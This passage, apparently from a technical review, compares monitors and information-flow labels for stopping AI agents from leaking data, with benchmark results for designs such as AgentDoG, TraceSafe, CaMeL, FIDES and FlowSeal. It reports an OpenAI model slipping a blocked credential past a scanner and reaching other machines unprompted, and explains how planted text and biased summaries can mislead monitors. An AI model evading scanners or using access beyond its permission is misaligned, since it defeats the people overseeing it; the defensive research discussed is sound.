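| Reread the whole record at every step | 8.8 million |
| Reread the whole record only before a send, at every 20th step | 484,000 |
| Read the newest step and a 1,000-token summary | 288,000 |

Caching reduces the computation needed, but the monitor still has to relate each new token to all the earlier ones, so a check late in the session takes more computation than an early one.

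A monitor that runs only before each send takes little compute and still reads the full record of what the agent did earlier. However, it can't stop the agent from opening a file it had no reason to open. Like Schneider's rule, it also relies on the system to recognise every send.

As with a rented model, an outside company that hosts the monitor also receives any secrets in the record.

### What a summary can lose

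A monitor that carries a summary has to select what to keep before it is clear which details will matter. Suppose the council's agent opens the roof estimate at step 3, and the monitor's summary records only that the agent "reviewed documents about the roof". When the agent drafts an email containing "£80,000" at step 40, the monitor has no record that the figure came from a confidential file.

In *TRACE*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared MAGE with their own monitor, also called TRACE. MAGE keeps a fixed-size memory of safety evidence and updates it as the agent works, while TRACE reads the full record. TRACE's "compressor" condenses the signs of danger in the record into 16 lists of numbers. Its "reader" then judges the original record using those lists as a guide, so it can still find details that the compressor left out. This design improves accuracy but doesn't save computation,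 because both parts read the record.

On LongSafety, a test with conversations of different lengths, MAGE's safety rate fell from 78% to 55% as the text got longer, while TRACE's fell from 79% to 76%. TRACE has some advantage in this comparison because it judges a finished record. MAGE updates its memory before the later steps have happened, and a DLP monitor also has to judge an unfinished record.

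A summary that draws attention to the right evidence can help a model catch more unsafe records than it would from the full text alone, as long as the original remains available. In another test, ASSEBench, Hong and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3-8B to classify records without a compressor or a memory, and it caught 64% of the unsafe ones. The same model caught 81% with MAGE's memory and 87% with TRACE.

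The agent's own program may also summarize the record to save space, which developers call context compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that in real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do six times as often as specifications of what to build. Wang and colleagues found that short handoffs between agents also tended to omit rules while keeping facts.

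If the monitor reads the agent's context after compaction, it loses those rules too. The system can avoid this by keeping a separate, complete log for the monitor. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) proposes another solution, a tool that extracts the user's constraints and stores them outside the summary. In Priya's case, such a tool might have kept "HR only until she has told her clients" even if the summary mentioned only her leaving date.

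### How accurately monitors judge a record

The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory developed AgentDoG, a family of small guard models trained on synthetic records of agents' work. *AgentDoG* (2026) defines a record as unsafe if any step in it is unsafe, even if the final reply looks harmless. A record is safe if the agent ignored a malicious instruction. For unsafe records, some versions of the guard also identify where the risk came from, what the agent did wrong and what harm resulted.

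In the first version of ATBench, which had 500 records, the 4-billion-parameter AgentDoG model classified 92.8% of them correctly. Llama Guard 3 caught only 6.8% of the unsafe records. AgentDoG's developers suggest that older guards do badly because they were trained mainly on single prompts and short conversations.

The laboratory later expanded ATBench to 1,000 records, about half of them unsafe, and the same AgentDoG model classified only 64.0% of the 1,000 correctly. The last column below is calculated from the published accuracy and detection rates.

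| Model | Correct overall | Unsafe records caught | Harmless records flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG 1.0, 4 billion parameters | 64.0% | 88.9% | 61% |
| AgentDoG 1.5, 4 billion parameters | 72.4% | 80.3% | 35% |
| AgentDoG 1.5, unified version | 78.4% | 75.7% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.7% | 87.1% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.4% | 71.0% | 18% |

The unified version learned two tasks together: diagnosing risks and judging whole records. It matches or beats much larger models, which makes frequent checks more practical. However, AgentDoG 1.5 writes out its reasoning before each verdict, which takes time.

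Even so, its false positive rate of 19% would be a serious problem in an office. If one session in 100 contained a leak, 10,000 sessions would produce about 76 correct alarms and 1,900 false ones, so only one alarm in 26 would be correct. A company's rates could be better or worse, because ATBench's records are synthetic and cover many kinds of harm. The laboratory that built AgentDoG also built the test, using a similar method to generate the records.

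### How the question changes the answer

In *TraceSafe*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 general models and seven specialised guards as monitors in a situation closer to DLP, where the agent has proposed a tool call that hasn't run yet. They took records of agents completing tasks correctly and edited each one to introduce one of 12 problems, such as a leaked password or a malicious instruction. Each record ends where the problem occurs, and there are about 90 records for each problem.

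The wording of the monitor's task made an enormous difference. These results are for one open model, Qwen3-14B:

| What the model had to decide | Unsafe records classified correctly | Harmless records misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Safe or unsafe | 88% | 86% |
| Safe or unsafe, with a description of the risks | 92% | 90% |
| Harmless, or one of four broad types of risk | 83% | 16% |
| Harmless, or one of 12 specific risks | 51% | 32% |

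The model flagged nearly everything when asked a yes-or-no question. It distinguished unsafe records from harmless ones far better when choosing among five categories, and its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each type) of 83.6% was the highest in the study. No model exceeded about 63% on a yes-or-no question.

The specialised guards tended to make the opposite error. One based on Llama 3 passed 98% of the harmless records but caught only 14% of the unsafe ones. Chen and colleagues report 19%, but their averages appear to include the harmless records by mistake. The 14% and the figures for unsafe records in the table above are averages of the 12 problems alone.

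In one of the 12 problems, which resembles the council's leak, the agent finds an internal value in an earlier result and later passes it to a tool that doesn't need it. Even with five categories, Qwen3-14B classified only 48% of these cases correctly, compared with 96% of cases in which the agent passed on personal details the user had supplied. A model with an overall accuracy of 84% can therefore still do poorly on the kind of leak a company most wants to stop.

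Chen and colleagues also compared the results with the models' scores on other tests. The correlation was 0.80 with a test that involves checking text against structured data. Tool calls and their outputs consist largely of structured data, so a monitor has to read that format accurately before it can recognise a leak. The correlation with resistance to jailbreaks was only 0.05, so a company choosing a monitor would learn little from its jailbreak score.

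### Long records and late alarms

In *TraceSafe*, accuracy stayed roughly level for records of up to 22,000 characters and rose for the longest ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that longer records contain more of the agent's behaviour relative to the fixed tool descriptions. However, *Slipstream* (2026) cites research in which models' accuracy fell by 13.9% to 85% as the text got longer, even though all the relevant information was still there.

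These findings are compatible. A record of 22,000 characters is only about 5,000 tokens, while an agent that works for hours can produce many times that. The unsafe records in *TraceSafe* also end at the problem, so the monitor rarely has to connect the latest action with a much earlier one. Chen and colleagues noticed that models were best at recognising problems near the end. The council's leak would be harder to detect if the agent opened the estimate 100 steps before it wrote the email.

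Most of these tests don't measure how soon the monitor detects a problem. *ATBench* (2026) gives each finished trajectory a single verdict and doesn't mark the step where the problem begins. *DreamGuard* (2026), which proposes another guard for agents, counts a success if the guard intervenes at any point before an unsafe trajectory ends. By that measure, a monitor that stopped an agent after it had sent 99 of 100 customer records would score as well as one that stopped it before it sent any.

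A better test for DLP would measure how much data had left by the time the monitor acted. The timing of the check also matters. *AgentDoG 1.5* describes an online guard that reviews the record before the agent delivers its final response. A check at that point can stop a leak in the response, but it can't recall an email the agent sent through a tool ten steps earlier.

Holding every send until the monitor has finished reading avoids this delay, but some leaks become recognisable only after part of the data has been sent. For instance, a monitor that withheld the complaint author's start year couldn't take back the department and office already sent.

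### OpenAI's monitor for long-running agents

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes problems with an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. In one case, a scanner blocked a credential, and the model then got it through using steps that each looked acceptable. The model had said, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was trying to get around the scanner. A monitor with access to those statements could have caught it fairly easily, but the next model might not state its intent so clearly.

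OpenAI paused internal use of the model and added a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory as it develops, looking for signs that the model is bypassing a safety boundary or a restriction set by the user. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. This suits a researcher supervising an experiment, but in a DLP system the user may be the wrong person to decide, because a clerk who wants to finish a task has a reason to dismiss the warning.

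OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions and that every action they missed was low severity.

This is encouraging but weak evidence of how well the monitor works. OpenAI didn't publish the detection rate, the false positive rate or the number of cases. The model may not have attempted the same misaligned action in each replay, because its behaviour varies and OpenAI couldn't reconstruct every situation exactly. OpenAI had also trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks. It doesn't state whether the replay used the retrained model, so this training may explain part of the result.

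OpenAI also rated the severity of the misses itself. In one, the model connected to other machines under its owner's account without a good reason, and tried and failed to reach machines belonging to other employees. A company whose machines held customer data might rate that miss higher than low severity.

The first version of the safeguards was deliberately conservative, and OpenAI has since been adjusting them to reduce unnecessary interruptions. It restored limited access to the model and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. But OpenAI might also have missed any circumvention that the monitor missed.

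### A commercial product that reviews the session

Bedrock Data, a security company unrelated to Amazon's Bedrock service, claims that its Agent DLP product can check each action against the earlier ones and then review the whole session. According to Help Net Security's *Bedrock Data enhances AI agent governance with intent-aware DLP*, the product also infers the user's intent, meaning the business purpose of the task. It can then alert the security team, mask the sensitive data or block the action.

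In the company's example, a name, a date of birth and a diagnosis appear at different points in a session, and Agent DLP masks one of them so that the full combination is never visible. The masking is meant to solve the aggregation problem.

Inferring intent could help with the over-exposure that Lin and colleagues measured. In their payment example, a monitor that correctly inferred the intent behind the request would have had a basis for removing the card number. But a wrong inference could block legitimate work or let a leak through. If a clerk asks the agent to "send the auditor what she needs", for example, the monitor would have to guess which fields that covers.

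The announcement cites no independent tests and gives no detection rate, false positive rate, or figure for its "minimal latency". Its only evidence is customer statements, one of them from an unnamed private equity firm. A buyer could learn more by replaying its own sessions, including harmless ones, through the product and measuring how much data leaves before the product acts.

### Text that influences the monitor

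A whole-trajectory monitor reads the web pages the agent has visited, which a filter that inspects only outgoing email does not check. Because the monitor, like the agent, is a language model, text on those pages can mislead it, so an attacker who controls one of them can try to influence the monitor's verdict as well as the agent's behaviour.

Summaries add another weakness. *Governance Decay* (2026) describes an attack in which hostile text biases the compaction of an agent's context so that the summary omits a legitimate rule. A monitor that summarizes the same material could lose a rule in the same way.

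The program can reduce the risk by supplying the company's policy at each check, separately from the record, so that no summary can remove it. It can also mark which text came from the user and which from a tool. But some of the models that Ray and Lan and colleagues tested made little use of this information, so marking the source doesn't guarantee that a monitor will disregard hostile text.

A company can also keep some checks that don't interpret language. Persuasive wording doesn't change the result of Schneider's one-bit rule, a list of approved domains or a check on labels attached to the data. The program can run these checks after the monitor and block the email if it fails any of them, even if the monitor has approved it.

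## Following the data with labels

Information-flow control records where data came from and who may receive it. The system labels each piece of data at its source, combines labels when the agent combines data, and checks the resulting label against the recipient before a tool sends anything. None of these steps requires interpreting the text.

### Label, join and check

Suppose a company's agent is writing a letter about Maria's pay rise. It opens a letter template, which anyone may read, and Maria's salary record, which only she and the payroll team may read.

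Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, represent a confidentiality label as the set of people who may read the data. If R(x) and R(y) are the reader sets of two pieces of data, anything that derives from both has this reader set:

R(x) ∩ R(y)

This is the join of the two labels, and it keeps only the people who may read both sources.

| Data | Who may read it |
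|---|---|
| Public template | Everyone |
| Salary record | Maria and payroll |
| Draft letter | Maria and payroll |
| Draft with a note that only payroll and Maria's manager may read | Payroll |

Before the agent sends the draft, the system checks that every recipient is in the draft's reader set. The agent may send the draft to payroll but not to a supplier, even if the supplier is only copied in. A join can remove readers but never add them. For example, once the agent adds the manager's note, even Maria can't receive the letter.

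The check ignores the wording, so the draft keeps its label if the agent paraphrases it, translates it or compresses it.

Labels can also record integrity, meaning whether an outsider could have tampered with the data. Anything derived from untrusted data is also untrusted. A policy can forbid the agent from sending email if untrusted data influenced the decision, which stops a planted instruction from making the agent send email even if no filter recognises the instruction.

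### One sentence with two labels

Labels distinguish the council's two identical budget emails. Anyone may read the playground reply, because it is based on a published notice, but only council staff may read the roof reply, because it is based on the confidential estimate. The system therefore allows the first email and blocks the second, which no stateless filter can do. In the notation of the two-trajectory proof, the verdict D(m) becomes D(m, ℓ), and the label ℓ differs between the two sessions.

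The hard part is labelling text that a model has written, because the text could depend on anything in the model's context. The cautious solution is to give the text the join of every label in the context. This is less strict than Schneider's one-bit rule, because the council's agent could still email a colleague after opening the roof estimate. But the agent couldn't email a supplier, even about a meeting time. An agent that opened two customers' bills in one session couldn't email either customer, because neither may read both bills.

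Labels can spread until they restrict almost everything. Costa and colleagues measured the effect on the AgentDojo benchmark with an agent based on GPT-4o. The agent completed 84% of harmless tasks without label checks and 42% with them, averaged equally across the benchmark's four simulated environments. In the environment based on Slack, a workplace chat program, completion fell from 93% to 20%.

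CaMeL and FIDES reduce this loss by keeping restricted data away from the model that plans the task. FlowSeal lets the agent read everything and uses a second model to decide which messages reveal protected data.

| | CaMeL | FIDES | FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the planning model reads | The user's request and descriptions of the tools | The request, unrestricted results and the names of hidden variables | Everything the agent retrieves |
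| What enforces the policy | An interpreter that runs the plan | A policy engine that checks each tool call | An interceptor on each write or share, with a second model |
| What has to be trustworthy | The user, planning model, interpreter, tools and labels | The user, planning model, policy engine, tools and labels | The interceptor, second model, tools and labels |
| Threat in the main tests | Instructions planted in data | Instructions planted in data | An outsider who asks for someone else's data |

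### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). As *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes it, a privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the plan and stores each tool result in a variable that the privileged model never reads. The interpreter also tags each value with its sources and permitted readers.

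Some steps, such as merging Maria's salary into the letter, need a language model. For these, the interpreter calls a quarantined model, which can read the data but can't use tools. Before each tool call, a policy function checks the arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call.

This design can solve the council's meeting problem. The privileged model writes "Can we meet at 3 pm?" without having read the estimate, so the sentence doesn't inherit the estimate's label. But the agent can't add new steps in response to what it reads. It can only choose between branches already in the plan.

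*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the planted instructions in AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of tasks. "Comparable" may overstate the result, since Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that designs such as CaMeL and FIDES reduce task completion by up to 30%. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, give CaMeL's completion rate as 67%, but the paper they cite for this figure is on another subject.

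Tallam and Miller, who work for SentinelAI, also estimate that the second model roughly doubles the number of model calls. At one to two seconds per call, reading ten emails separately could take more than ten seconds. They report that reusing earlier plans and replacing some model calls with ordinary programs cut the delay by up to half in internal tests.

CaMeL detects a violation only when the plan reaches the forbidden call. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, checks the plan before any tool runs. It converts the plan into a finite-state machine, and a program called a model checker searches for any path that breaks a rule. If it finds one, the privileged model receives a description of that path and tries to repair the plan.

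The council could use this for its rule that a person must review the agent's work between opening a confidential file and sending an email. A plan without the review would fail before the agent opened the file. CaMeL would still have to check reader sets while the plan runs, because they can depend on which records the agent retrieves.

### FIDES

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, lets the planning model (the planner) choose each step after seeing the result of the previous one. If a tool returns data with a stricter label than the planner's context has, FIDES can store the data in a variable and show the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass that name to another tool, and FIDES fills in the data after the planner has chosen the call, so an agent can forward emails without its planner reading them.

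Sometimes the planner needs information from a variable. It can open the variable, but the data's label is then added to the planner's context and restricts its later actions. Or it can send a quarantined model a question that allows only a short answer, such as "Does this email request a meeting?" A policy can exempt a yes-or-no answer from the usual restrictions because one bit is too little to carry a planted instruction.

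That exemption is riskier for secrets because several yes-or-no answers can together reveal a figure, as with the council's roof budget. The system would therefore also have to count the answers. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of the version they tested.

The AgentDojo tests covered 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacks, all with GPT-4o. The "hide everything" planner in the table stores every untrusted result in a variable and can never read what is stored there. Completion rates are for harmless sessions and give the four environments equal weight.

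| Planner | Successful attacks, no label checks | Successful attacks, with checks | Tasks completed, no label checks | Tasks completed, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 152 | 0 | 84% | 42% |
| Hide everything | 0 | 0 | 47% | 46% |
| FIDES | 21 | 0 | 61% | 50% |

The label checks stopped every attack, whichever planner the agent used, except for a few cases that AgentDojo counted as successful attacks but Costa and colleagues judged to be harmless, permitted by the policy or scored wrongly. FIDES completed more tasks than the basic planner with the same checks, though still far fewer than an unprotected agent. With o1, a stronger reasoning model from OpenAI, FIDES's lead over the basic planner grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

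Costa and colleagues give no figures for the delay or token use their design adds. They note that each question to the quarantined model increases both, and that they hadn't optimised the design.

These results are weak evidence about leaks that happen without an attacker. In the tests, FIDES hid data only because of the data's integrity label, never because the data was confidential. Kolluri and colleagues, who use the same policies, also let an agent send data to recipients outside the data's reader set if no untrusted data influenced the decision. That is reasonable if the aim is to stop planted instructions, since the user presumably wanted the transfer.

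But nobody planted anything in Lin and colleagues' payment example. If the payment record came from a trusted source, this policy would let the agent send the auditor the card number. A DLP policy should therefore check the reader set on every send. The card number would also need its own label, because with a single label on the whole record, the auditor could read either all of it or none.

Hiding data doesn't fully solve the spreading problem either. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tested FIDES and a rival, NeuroTaint, on 140 cases in which no data passed from the source to the tool. FIDES appears to have wrongly flagged 94 of them and NeuroTaint only one. But of 14 harmless cases with several sources or overlapping topics, NeuroTaint wrongly flagged all 14 and FIDES nine.

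### FlowSeal

In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) designed FlowSeal for a personal assistant that takes questions from outsiders about someone else's data. The data's owner, or a program, first registers each sensitive record and the people who may receive it. An interceptor then examines every tool call that writes or shares something. It allows messages to trusted recipients and blocks those to blacklisted ones.

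For any other recipient, the interceptor sends the proposed message to a separate model, along with the protected records that the recipient isn't authorised to see. This content checker returns "SAFE" or "BLOCKED". It isn't given the conversation, so the outsider can't use the conversation to influence its output.

The label therefore only triggers a check, and the content checker decides whether the message can go out. An assistant that has read a diagnosis can still send harmless messages, but the guarantee is weaker because it depends on the checker. Shim and colleagues prove that protected data can't reach an unauthorised recipient through an intercepted call unless the content checker makes a mistake.

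FlowSeal also makes little use of the agent's history. It treats every registered record as relevant from the start, even if the agent has never opened it. If the council registered the roof estimate, the checker would compare the estimate with "The budget is £80,000" in both the roof and playground sessions, so it couldn't distinguish the two emails. The designers could fix this by adding a record to the comparison only after the agent reads it.

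Shim and colleagues compared FlowSeal with written instructions for an agent to verify who is asking and get the data owner's consent. The agent used DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model, and each test covered 105 scenarios, run three times. The figures are the share of sensitive items that leaked.

| How the disclosure happened | Written consent rules | FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| The agent treated it as joint work on a shared page | 52.2% | 0.5% |
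| The agent deleted false records, which revealed that the remaining ones were true | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| The request came by email and the agent wrote the data on a shared page | 43.8% | 2.2% |

(For the last row, Shim and colleagues give the figure for written rules as 38.5% in one passage.)

The consent rules failed in that cross-channel test because the agent didn't connect the email with what it wrote on the page. FlowSeal intercepts writes in both applications and compares each with the protected records, so it doesn't need to make that connection. Much of its advantage therefore comes from where it checks.

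Shim and colleagues then disabled parts of FlowSeal in the shared-page test. Without the interceptor, the leak rate rose from 0.5% to 28.4%. When they replaced the content checker with a rule that allowed every message to an unknown recipient, it rose to 24.9%. A rule that blocked every such message kept leaks at 1.3%, but the agent completed none of its harmless tasks. With the checker working, it completed 72.4%. (That 1.3% is odd, because the rule should have stopped every leak. Either some data left by another route or the model that scored the tests made mistakes.)

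The content checker can miss a leak that strict labels would catch. Shim and colleagues identify paraphrase as its main weakness, particularly when a sensitive value is part of a longer sentence. They also warn, without having tested it, that a fact split across several messages could pass because the checker judges each message separately. Under CaMeL or FIDES, every paraphrase or fragment of a record would inherit the record's reader set. A company could combine the designs by strictly enforcing labels on its most sensitive records and using a content checker for the rest. It could also show the checker what the recipient has already received.

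In a small test on real Gmail and Notion accounts, a defence that used a model to judge each disclosure leaked 34.7% of items, while FlowSeal leaked none. The test counted only exact copies of sensitive facts, so it couldn't have detected paraphrased leaks.

Compared with no defence, FlowSeal added $0.017 (about 18%) to the cost of each run and 37% to the reported time. Shim and colleagues measured both during attacks, when blocked messages cause extra attempts, so both increases may be smaller in harmless sessions.

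The time figure may understate the delay. Shim and colleagues list 5.44 seconds per run without a defence, but each run made about 47 model calls, which would allow only 0.12 seconds per call. For their live test, they report similar figures as the gap between calls. If 5.44 seconds is also the gap between calls, FlowSeal's longer gaps and additional calls would make a full run about 67% longer.

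In Costa and colleagues' design for FIDES, a separate program checks the labels, and the language model can't override it. Shim and colleagues, who didn't test FIDES, contradict this by describing it as leaving enforcement to the model.

### Approving an exception

Some legitimate transfers break the rules. Maria may want payroll to send her salary details to a mortgage lender, who isn't in the record's reader set. Somebody has to approve the release, a step researchers call declassification. If the system asks for approval too often, people start approving requests without reading them. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) calls for principled rules on when a system can safely relax a label.

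Labels can nevertheless reduce the number of approvals. Many agents already ask a person before any action with significant consequences, whereas a system with labels needs to ask only when an action fails a check. Kolluri and colleagues counted the approvals that several agents would need on AgentDojo, including their own design, Prudentia, which builds on FIDES and shows the planner the labels and policies so that it can avoid violations. These results are for o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI.

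| Agent | Approvals needed | Tasks completed without any approval |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Basic planner with label checks | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

The approval counts are totals for the tasks each agent completed, averaged over five runs. They leave out failed tasks, in which agents often retried blocked actions, so a real user would probably see more requests. Kolluri and colleagues also assume that the person always makes the right decision.

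Prudentia can further reduce approvals by asking the user to vouch for a source. If an email contains ten tasks, the user can approve the email once instead of all ten actions. This changes only the email's integrity label. Kolluri and colleagues decided against a similar shortcut for confidential data, because whether a release is appropriate depends on the situation. Maria's consent to send her salary to a lender doesn't make her salary public. For DLP, each exception would still need its own decision.

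FlowSeal asks the data's owner for consent, so it doesn't rely on a user who is in a hurry to finish a task. But when Shim and colleagues told owners to consent, the agent disclosed only 32.7% of the requested items, compared with 61% to 86% under the other defences. The agent asked for consent less often, so legitimate requests went unanswered.

The scope of an approval is also unclear. Shim and colleagues state that an approval applies to the named records, but their published algorithm allows any message to a recipient on the trusted list. If an approval adds the lender to that list, the lender could also receive Maria's medical records. An approval should specify both the record and the recipient.

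### Wrong and missing labels

All these systems depend on correct labels at the source. Costa and colleagues infer who may read an email from its sender and recipients, but they acknowledge that people may have shared it more widely. In that case, the label lists too few readers and the system blocks harmless messages. Leaks occur when a label lists too many readers. For example, if somebody saves Maria's salary record in a folder open to all staff and the system copies the folder's permissions, the agent could send the record to any employee and every check would pass. When Wang and colleagues tested audience fields at handoffs, errors in those fields caused leaks in the same way.

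Giving unlabelled data the strictest label is safer, but it blocks more messages and triggers more requests for approval. FlowSeal protects only registered records, so it misses anything nobody thought to register. The policies also need maintenance. Tallam and Miller warn that a large organisation may have hundreds of tools, each with its own policy function, and that these functions can become inconsistent. They recommend shared rules that the organisation can test and update in one place.

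A label can also disappear when data passes through a tool that doesn't preserve it. Suppose the council's agent saves a summary of the roof estimate as a plain text file, and another agent opens it a week later. Costa and colleagues' formal model labels whatever a tool writes, so the summary would keep its restriction, but in practice the file system and the second agent also have to preserve the label. *SPA* (2026) keeps labels from one user query to the next, which helps when an agent remembers earlier work. For routes that the label system doesn't cover, a list of approved domains can limit where data goes.

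Handoffs between agents can remove labels even if each agent is secure on its own. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL and running on GPT-5.2. A user asked the coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. A database agent fetched the records, which contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outsider.

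Both agents kept the records away from their planning models. But the coordinating agent included the summary in its written request to a notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole request as a trusted instruction from its user, so it messaged Julie and also emailed the outsider.

Peters-Gill and colleagues' solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data through separate channels and passes the labels on with the data. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The gap between agents is real, but the benchmark's attacks rarely exploited it. Multi-CaMeL also reduced task completion, but only modestly for the strongest models.

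These tests used no policies about who may read the data, so they measured whether attackers could take control of an agent, not whether it sent data to the wrong person. Passing on the labels would still help with an accidental leak such as Priya's. Her leaving date would reach the scheduling agent with a reader set that excluded her clients, and a program could block the email even if the model ignored the restriction.

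### Leaks that correct labels miss

An agent can reveal a secret through its choice of action. Suppose the council's agent sends brochure A to a supplier if the roof budget is above £75,000, and brochure B otherwise. Both brochures are public, so both pass a check on their content. But a supplier who knows the rule learns whether the budget is above £75,000.

The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) notes that unsafe behaviour can come from the influence of data as well as from its content. Costa and colleagues guarantee protection only against direct flows, in which the data itself reaches a tool. They argue that blocking every indirect flow would be too restrictive, because an agent that had read a secret could then send almost nothing to the public. In *Ghost in the Agent*, FIDES appears to have detected 17 of 40 indirect flows, compared with 37 for NeuroTaint.

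*SPA* treats the condition that led to an action as one of the action's sources, so the brochure would inherit the budget's label and the system would block it. Even then, an outsider might learn something from how long the agent takes or how many requests it makes. Tallam and Miller suggest limiting the number of times an agent can repeat a step when that number depends on confidential data.

Aggregation is harder for labels to catch, but they can help when the facts come from a restricted source. In the case of the anonymous complaint, the agent needs the author's identity before it can reveal their department or office. Each answer therefore derives from that identity, and a label on it that excludes the manager would block all four answers.

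But in Patil and colleagues' example, separate agents hold the facts that together suggest John has a heart problem. If the questioner is entitled to see each fact, the join of their labels also permits the questioner to see the combination. A join only preserves restrictions already on the data, so it can't add one for a secret that appears only when the facts are combined. The company would also need a list of sensitive combinations or a running record of what each person has learned.
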